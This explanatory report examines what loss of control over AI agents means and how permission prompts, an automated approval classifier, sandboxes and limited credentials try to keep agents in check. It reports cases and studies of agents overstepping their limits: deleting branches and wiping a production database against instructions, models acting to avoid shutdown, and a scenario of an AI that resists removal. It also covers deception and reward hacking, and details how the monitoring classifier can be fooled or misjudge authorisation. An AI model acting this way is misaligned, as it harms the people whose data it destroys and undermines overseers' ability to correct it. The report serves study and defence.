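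A company can also control an agent without being held responsible for what it does. Perplexity's servers supplied the instructions for moving around Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit attributed the access to customers who may not have chosen any of the individual steps. That may be a sensible reading of an anti-hacking law, but it does little to show who could have made the assistant act differently.

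Defenders of the fourth proposal can answer that responsibility still encourages control, because people who expect to pay for accidents try to prevent them. But responsibility has this effect only if the person who pays can change how the system operates. A clerk who has to pay for bad refunds can't stop the agent from proposing 400 an hour, while a company that has to pay has a reason to slow the agent down or hire more clerks.

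## How serious must overreach be to count as loss of control?

Suppose an agent deletes one abandoned branch on a shared server. Nobody authorised the deletion or could have stopped it in time, and the agent would have deleted the branch even if a colleague had been using it. This is a loss of control by any of the first three criteria, but most programmers would call it a nuisance. Under the fifth proposal, only events that do severe harm and are hard to contain or reverse count as loss of control, and anything smaller is a malfunction.

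Existing definitions set very different thresholds. Ying and colleagues count any unauthorised external effect that no safeguard interrupts, however minor. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that sets the threshold lower still. It covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that includes a system that attempts a forbidden deletion, even if the server rejects it.

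At the other extreme, Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and they explicitly distinguish this from today's cases of unintended behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) falls in between. It requires a model to diverge so far from its authorised constraints that an operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, but those outcomes need not be catastrophic.

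Other industries use "loss of control" for events of very different severity, so their usage doesn't settle how serious an AI agent's overreach must be. Stix and colleagues found that in the car industry the term can mean a skid that takes the car off the driver's intended path, whether or not it hits anything. In the nuclear industry it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

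Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose three degrees of severity. Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control, causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The degrees depend on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues use economic cost to estimate both. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion by adjusting a US government threshold for inflation. In a 2011 assessment, the government used $1 billion to identify cyberattacks on data of national importance. The same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which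 would have made the boundary about ten times lower.

Costs are converted to a score with the formula

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about seven points, and the lower boundary is at 62. The table applies the formula to four cases. The first three costs are invented, and the last is the top of Stix and colleagues' scale.

| Case | Cost | Score | Degree |
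|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly deleted branch | $1,000 | 20 | Deviation |
| Wiped production database | $1 million | 41 | Deviation |
| Agent that locks administrators out of vital infrastructure and resists removal | $10 billion | 68 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $550 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Stix and colleagues classify as deviation a real case in which an agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Their example of bounded loss of control is a published scenario in which hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

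Persistence concerns whether a harm can be interrupted, not whether it can be reversed. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through, rather than standing the fallen ones up again. A permanently deleted branch can therefore score low on persistence, because the deletion is over and nothing is left to interrupt. Even the permanent loss of a database with no backup could count as a deviation rather than loss of control.

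An agent that nobody can recall is harder to classify if it does little damage. It might keep copying itself between neglected servers and send only a few pointless messages a day. Under the cost threshold it counts as a deviation, although deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. Bengio and colleagues' definition could include it, because it operates outside anyone's control and finding every copy might be extremely expensive. The published graph cannot show such a case, because Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately and used the same cost figure for both axes.

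Stix and colleagues defend their lower boundary with a survey of the literature. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. All 12 were above the boundary: eight were in the bounded category and four ended in extinction. They infer that the term does not cover smaller events. This is weak evidence, because they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, most of which did not use the term. People who write detailed scenarios about the future of AI have little reason to include smaller events such as lost branches.

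Their argument about the European Union's code of practice is better. The code's definition, which refers to losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, seems to cover the wiping of the database. But the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one company's database would hardly qualify. That is a good reason to read the definition narrowly, but it doesn't show that the company controlled its agent.

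### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two ways of losing control. In active loss of control, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight, for example by disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems, sometimes under competitive pressure, until they can no longer review those decisions, even though no system resists oversight.

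Passive loss of control is the hardest kind to tell from delegation because it begins as delegation. Suppose an insurer lets an agent settle small claims. Staff check every decision in the first year, but only one in twenty in the second, because they rarely find a mistake. The agent then takes on larger claims, and nobody replaces the experienced assessors when they retire. By the fifth year, a manager can read the agent's explanation of a decision but can't tell whether the decision was right.

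Everyone who extended the agent's authority was entitled to do so, and the agent stayed within its scope. Because it never overreached, we can't use the seriousness of overreach to judge whether control was lost. The staff could still have reviewed the claims and taken the work back in the second year, but not in the fifth. No single event marks the change. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be impossible to say when control was lost.

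Some evidence supports parts of this process. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. In another experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings suggest how reviewers could lose the skill or the will to review. They do not show that whole institutions are losing control, and Bengio and colleagues call such wider effects highly speculative.

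Research on loss of control often leaves out the passive kind. Bengio and colleagues' chapter covers only active loss of control and discusses some passive cases under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. By contrast, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts both overdependence on AI and groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene as "accidental" loss of control.

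For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions like trading halts on a stock exchange. They make sense for agents that are bidding against each other, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the trouble. They would do little for the insurer, because it would have nobody to take over the work, like the company that has forgotten how to process orders by hand.

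### How good is the evidence for severe loss of control?

Risto Uuk and colleagues review the evidence for the active kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The 19 studies they examine cover eight properties that could help an AI system gain power and resist correction. Three of the authors rated each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
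- Content validity: does it cover all the important aspects of the property?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

The review called a study's evidence "speculative" if the study had a serious failing on any of the three criteria. If it had no serious failing but raised concerns on most of the criteria, the review called its evidence "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported the claim being tested. For example, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in crisis scenarios and found that they acted to avoid being shut down. The review rated this as weakly plausible evidence of self-preservation, partly because a harmful action was the only way for a model to achieve its goal in these scenarios, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

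Six properties were rated weakly plausible: self-preservation, agency, persuasion, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one during training). Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it had opposite results. Situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

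The review rates loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. A dangerous property that nobody has tested well would get a poor rating even if it were common. The review also doesn't combine the eight properties into an estimate of overall risk, because no validated model shows how they interact.

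The ratings depend a good deal on how strict the raters are. About 79% of individual scores were the middle one, "proceed with caution". In the review's sensitivity analysis, stricter scoring leaves only strategic deception as weakly plausible, while more generous scoring raises both deception and agency to "highly plausible". Better experiments may not fully remove this dependence, since nobody can responsibly test whether an agent could escape into the real world by letting it try.

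The evidence is also old for a fast-moving field, as the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and counted this as situational awareness. The disagreement is partly about what counts as situational awareness, because a model may recognise a test from its training data without knowing much about itself. But a low rating for models from 2025 is weak evidence that later models would also rate low.

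Finally, the review covers less than its definition of loss of control does. It defines the term as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, and the wiped database arguably meets that definition. But the review assesses only evidence about systems that seek power, leaving out passive loss of control and cases where people delegate decisions to the system outright. Its conclusion therefore doesn't address whether the insurer lost control or how often agents delete the wrong thing.

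### The case for each threshold

The main argument for a low threshold is that small failures can have the same causes as large ones. An agent that misreads "clean up" may delete an abandoned branch on one server and a customer database on another, depending only on what it can access. A company that recorded only the database deletion would miss the chance to learn from the smaller failure. Even Stix and colleagues accept that some contained incidents may be "canaries in the coal mine".

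Whether a small failure warns of a severe one depends more on its kind than its size. Bengio and colleagues argue that the scenarios they describe would require AI systems that are much more capable than today's and that use those capabilities to undermine oversight. Misreading a request is weak evidence of that risk. Disabling a monitor to finish a trivial task is stronger evidence, even if it does no damage.

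The argument for a high threshold is that a term covering every error doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a day and 1% involved some overreach, it would have 100 daily losses of control, and its staff would soon stop treating the term as a reason to investigate. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" in this way would also make people sceptical of the serious risks.

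Governments have another reason to define loss of control narrowly. The most drastic responses Gruetzemacher describes include shutting down power infrastructure, which could itself endanger people on life support. Officials who may have to order such a shutdown need a category that excludes incidents like deleted branches. Gruetzemacher adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition because it narrows the range of incidents to plan for.

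That is a good reason for emergency planners to use a high threshold, but a poor reason for others to do so. Losing a database could ruin a small firm while causing far less than $1.4 billion in damage. A threshold based on harm is also hard to apply during an event. An agent that has escaped its operators but hasn't yet done any damage would rate zero for severity, though this may be the best time to stop it.

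Severity is better treated as a measure of how much a loss of control matters than as a test of whether one happened. The team whose branch disappeared can then record that the agent acted outside its scope and look for the cause without declaring an emergency. Before a wrong decision does any harm, the insurer can ask whether its staff can still review claims.

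## Does approving each step keep an agent under control?

Making an agent ask before every action seems to be the simplest way to prevent overreach. If the agent had to ask before deleting the remote branches, approval would authorise the deletion and refusal would stop it, which would satisfy the first two criteria for control. But this works only if people read the requests, understand them and refuse the bad ones. The clerk with nine seconds for each refund had no time to do so, and many programmers don't seem to do so either.

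### Four ways to check an agent

Companies can use one of four arrangements or combine them. A person can approve each action, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Software can also check each action before it runs and involve a person only after repeatedly blocking the agent. The table applies each arrangement to the request to clean up old branches.

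| Arrangement | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Approving each action** | The delete command, just before it runs | The user doesn't understand the command or has stopped reading |
| **Approving a plan** | "Find the old branches, then delete them" | The plan doesn't mention the shared server |
| **Watching and interrupting** | The agent's progress as it works | The branches are gone before the user reacts |
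| **Automated check** | Usually nothing | The software misjudges what the user authorised |

A plan is easy to understand but omits details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level command. A prompt for a single command is exact but can be impossible to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run the script setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that file edits and plans come with the most informative displays, but most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

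Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that even someone who understands every command may approve a series of steps whose combined outcome nobody authorised. The agent must also ask before it does something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request made afterwards notification rather than control.

### Approval fatigue

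People who must answer many similar requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single actions by reflex.

These figures alone don't prove it. If 97% of the actions were harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. The gap does suggest that people will object when a request describes something they have an opinion about.

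Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports had both problems. Because every report describes damage, we can't tell from them how often automatic approval leads to it.

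Approval fatigue seems to affect even programmers who review code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This matters because reviewing the code can't reveal everything an agent did to produce it. If the agent read a password file along the way, the finished program may contain no trace of it.

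Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, and all these figures are self-reported, from a sample not meant to be representative. But it gives reason to doubt that a warning or a training course would fix the problem.

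Approval fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. A tool could use them to decide which actions to allow without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to decide for the user next time. Otherwise, if a user approved 50 deletions without reading them, the agent would stop asking before it deleted things.

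### Has oversight lapsed or changed?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of usage data, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

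Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight rather than a lapse. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

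The increase in interruptions is weak evidence that people are still overseeing the agent well. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, but someone who has turned the prompts off can correct it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the total number of corrections fell. The people who interrupt most may also be those who still approve actions, not those who turned the prompts off. Anthropic mentions other explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

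Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic had a model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

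Wu and colleagues' survey gives some support to both interpretations. Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked for. About a third had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Only 20% of all the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

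Agents also stop on their own to consult the user. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to ask for approval before acting (11%). These stops are especially useful when nobody is watching. A question like "do you mean the remote branches too?" would have prevented the branch deletion.

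An agent that confidently misreads a request has no reason to ask the user about it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. This suggests that asking helps, but agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways.

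Usage data aren't enough to determine whether oversight has lapsed, because they don't show how many harmful actions people missed. To find out, someone has to plant a harmful action and see whether people catch it.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic reported such an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that serves as the automated check in auto mode.

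The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have blocked 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might have kept them attentive, but that would not have been enough on its own.

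Suppose the overseer in the off-switch game approves 86.4% of bad actions, as these testers did, and blocks 3% of good ones. In the original example, consulting this overseer raises the expected value from 1 to only about 1.6, while a perfect overseer would raise it to 7. The improvement is too small to justify much confidence in human approval.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since they were not protecting their own code or their employer's database and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a change to its own product, and outsiders can't check from the published account whether the chosen commands favored the classifier.

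An independent experiment found a much smaller difference between people and software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on automated review by a model, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that approving each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, automated review about 54%, and standing rules about 40%. The difference between the first two is too small for a study of this size to establish which is better.

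People may have done so much better in Yan's study because the task was easier. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the session was short, and the actions were familiar ones, like spending money or deleting messages. In Anthropic's study, a single bad command appeared among dozens of routine ones. Work with coding agents is closer to Anthropic's study, because most requests are harmless and users are usually right to expect the next one to be harmless too.

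Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. The same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on fragile systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

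### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data.

Each tool call goes through up to three tiers, as Anthropic described them in its account of how it built the feature:

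1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without further checks. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow standing rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any shell command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the creation of sub-agents.

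The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. On a set of real cases of overreach, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and both together missed 17%.

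In the original design, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent might give a persuasive but false reason for a bad action, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

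In a case like "cancel my job", this restriction prevents the classifier from determining whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action isn't authorised merely because it serves the user's goal, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction to fix it. The classifier also applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging or changing other people's jobs. Users and companies can adapt these rules, but the instructions for interpreting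 authorisation are the same for everyone.

In the branch deletion case, the delete command would go to the classifier, which should block it because the agent itself chose to delete the remote branches.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent test of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tool call in the test that the user's own message had asked for. The check therefore mainly protects against agents that exceed their instructions, not against users who give bad ones. Anthropic makes an exception for a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier is supposed to block even if the user asks for them.

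The instructions a sub-agent receives look like a user's, so the classifier checks the task before the first agent hands it over. At that point it can still compare the task with what the user said and refuse the handover. The classifier also reviews everything the sub-agent did once it finishes, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results, which would be too late to save a branch the sub-agent had deleted.

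When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. This makes mistaken blocks tolerable. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then at Anthropic's error rates the classifier would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so most blocks would be false alarms. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and a human takes over. If no human is available, the session ends.

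The last resort is therefore the same human approver who did so badly in Anthropic's experiment. But a user who gets a request only after three refusals has a good reason to read it, unlike one answering the fiftieth routine prompt of the day.

Whether auto mode keeps people in control depends on what control means. If it means that the agent stays within the authority it was granted, an accurate classifier is enough, even if the user never looks. If it means that people can observe and correct the agent, the user still has to watch, because the classifier can block an action without anyone learning that the agent attempted it. Auto mode also lets Anthropic make some decisions the user would otherwise make, because Anthropic wrote the instructions for deciding what counts as the user's permission.

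### Mistaking one permission for another

The 17% miss rate is based on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached inside Anthropic, of which the classifier missed about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

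It is harder to tell whether an action is authorised than whether it is dangerous. Erasing a database looks dangerous to anyone, but deleting a particular branch may be exactly what the user wanted or may destroy a colleague's work. The commands in Anthropic's August study were clearly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% success rate doesn't measure how well it distinguishes authorised actions from similar-looking unauthorised ones.

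Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this directly in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they cover and how much is at stake. For each request, Ji and colleagues decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

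Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which the second tier allows without examination. But the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine, and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions, the type of case Anthropic used to explain the system. Turning on auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

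| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's controlled study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's internal cases | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| AmPermBench, examined by the classifier | 91 actions in ambiguous tasks | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with the 17%. They deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items next to each other, such as two jobs with nearly identical names, so their rate does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. They also tested only one model, in simulated environments, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, although a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases.

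The pattern of errors still supports Anthropic's diagnosis. The classifier missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item, but 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. It also blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when the stakes were higher. Ji and colleagues suspect that it responds to how drastic an action looks rather than to whether the user authorised that particular target. The comparison is uncertain because the mix of tasks also differed, but the explanation is plausible for a classifier that had no information about who owned the branch or job.

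AmPermBench had no human approvers, so it doesn't show that people would do better. A tired user might approve the deletion of the wrong branch even more readily than the classifier did. But a user who knows a colleague is still working on that branch has the information the classifier lacks.

Outside researchers have since found other failures in auto mode, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response to some of them. For example, Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic actions designed to get past it. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

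In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The case for auto mode is therefore stronger for users who would otherwise approve everything than for the few who read each request and know what it affects.

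### Asking less often and showing more

An agent could ask for approval only when an action matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain. It describes alternatives such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting agents while they work, and operators can choose among them based on a task's length and stakes.

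Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible looks promising. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about those would make fewer than two requests in a run of 200 actions. However, something has to recognise them, and a harmless-looking script may contain an irreversible action. If it missed one, the user would not know there was anything to approve.

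*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, decides which actions need approval mainly by their location and type. Its agents can edit files in the user's working folders without asking. They always ask before changing other files in the user's home directory, because such a change could loosen the agent's own restrictions. They also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. No type of action that normally needs approval has yet become fully automatic.

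Yan's study suggests that asking people for approval less often isn't enough to keep an agent under control. People in the third group could set a rule to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Setting rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group still let more overreach through than the others. People mostly said yes when asked, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

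The content of an approval request may therefore matter as much as its frequency. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's agent platform lets a person change the details of a proposed action instead of only accepting or refusing it. With these features, the user in the branch deletion case might have seen that the command would permanently remove 14 branches from the shared server, and that 3 of them had changed that week. The user could then have taken those 3 off the list.

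## Do limits stated in words bind an agent, or must software enforce them?

If an agent asks a user to approve a list of branches to delete, the user has to read the list to catch any that should be kept. The user could instead set a limit before the agent starts, either by writing "don't delete anything on the shared server" in the instructions or by giving the agent an account that cannot delete anything there. The written limit works only if the agent still has the instruction when it matters, interprets it correctly and follows it. With the restricted account, the server rejects any deletion the agent attempts.

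### What words and software can express

Software can enforce a limit only if a program can tell whether an action would break it. For example, the operating system can enforce "No network access" by refusing every connection. "Do not affect other people's work" does not meet this condition, and no file permission corresponds to it, because the same edit to the same file may help one colleague and disrupt another's work.

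*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes resource scoping, which specifies the files, data and tools an agent may use, from task scoping, which specifies the work it may do. Software enforces resource limits well because it can list the resources and check each request against the list. Open-ended tasks are harder to reduce to a list of operations.

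An organisation can approximate a limit stated in words with one that software can enforce. For example, a server could let the agent delete only branches that its user created. That would protect most colleagues' work, but it would stop the agent from deleting a colleague's branch even if the colleague had asked for it, and would let the agent delete a branch that the user created and a colleague has since taken over.

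Unlike software limits, written instructions take no technical skill to write and can cover situations that nobody listed. But South and colleagues note that a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and that an attacker can plant text that leads the agent to disregard its instructions. They conclude that natural language is too unreliable to be an agent's only limit.

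One proposal is to use a language model to translate the user's words into rules. For example, a user writes that the agent may use the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model turns this into a formal policy that lists the permitted directories and excludes a folder called "financials2023". The user then corrects and approves the policy. The model may still misread the user, but people can inspect the policy for mistakes, and ordinary software then applies the same policy to every action.

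However, a user may miss an error in a long policy, especially if they approve it by reflex. The policy can also become outdated. If the team later puts invoices in a permitted project directory, the old policy may let the agent read them.

### How software enforces limits

The main principle, least privilege, is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends that every program and user have only the privileges necessary for the job. This mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even if nobody distrusts the program. For example, an agent fixing a failing test would get access to one project but not to the shared server.

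Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A payroll program needs the same files every month, but an agent fixing a test may find that the fault is in another team's code. Its principal must either grant it extra access in advance, which it may never need, or extend its access during the run.

A sandbox restricts what the programs inside it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. By default, the agent can change files only in its working directory, and its network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved servers. The operating system applies the same restrictions to any script the agent runs, which helps when a user cannot tell what a script contains. Anthropic stresses that both restrictions are needed, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send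 secret files to an outsider, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox. Neither restriction stops the agent from ruining files in its working directory.

The list of approved servers is an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer rules that state what is permitted to rules that state what is forbidden, because mistakes in the first kind are easier to notice. If an allowlist omits a server that the agent needs, the connection fails and someone soon finds out, whereas a connection to a dangerous server missing from a list of forbidden ones succeeds, perhaps without anyone noticing. But an allowlist controls only where the agent sends data, not what it sends. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes out of the sandbox were among those that led Anthropic to revise its designs.

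Organisations can also limit an agent's credentials, the passwords or digital tokens that give it access to a service. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's real credentials stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot leak them. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a limited credential that works only with an intermediary program. The intermediary checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch configured for its task, and then adds the real credential. Deleting a branch on the server also involves sending a change, so this check should have stopped the branch deletion, however the agent interpreted "clean up".

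A credential can also expire when the task ends. This prevents anyone, including a thief, from using it later, but it does not restrict what the agent does during the task.

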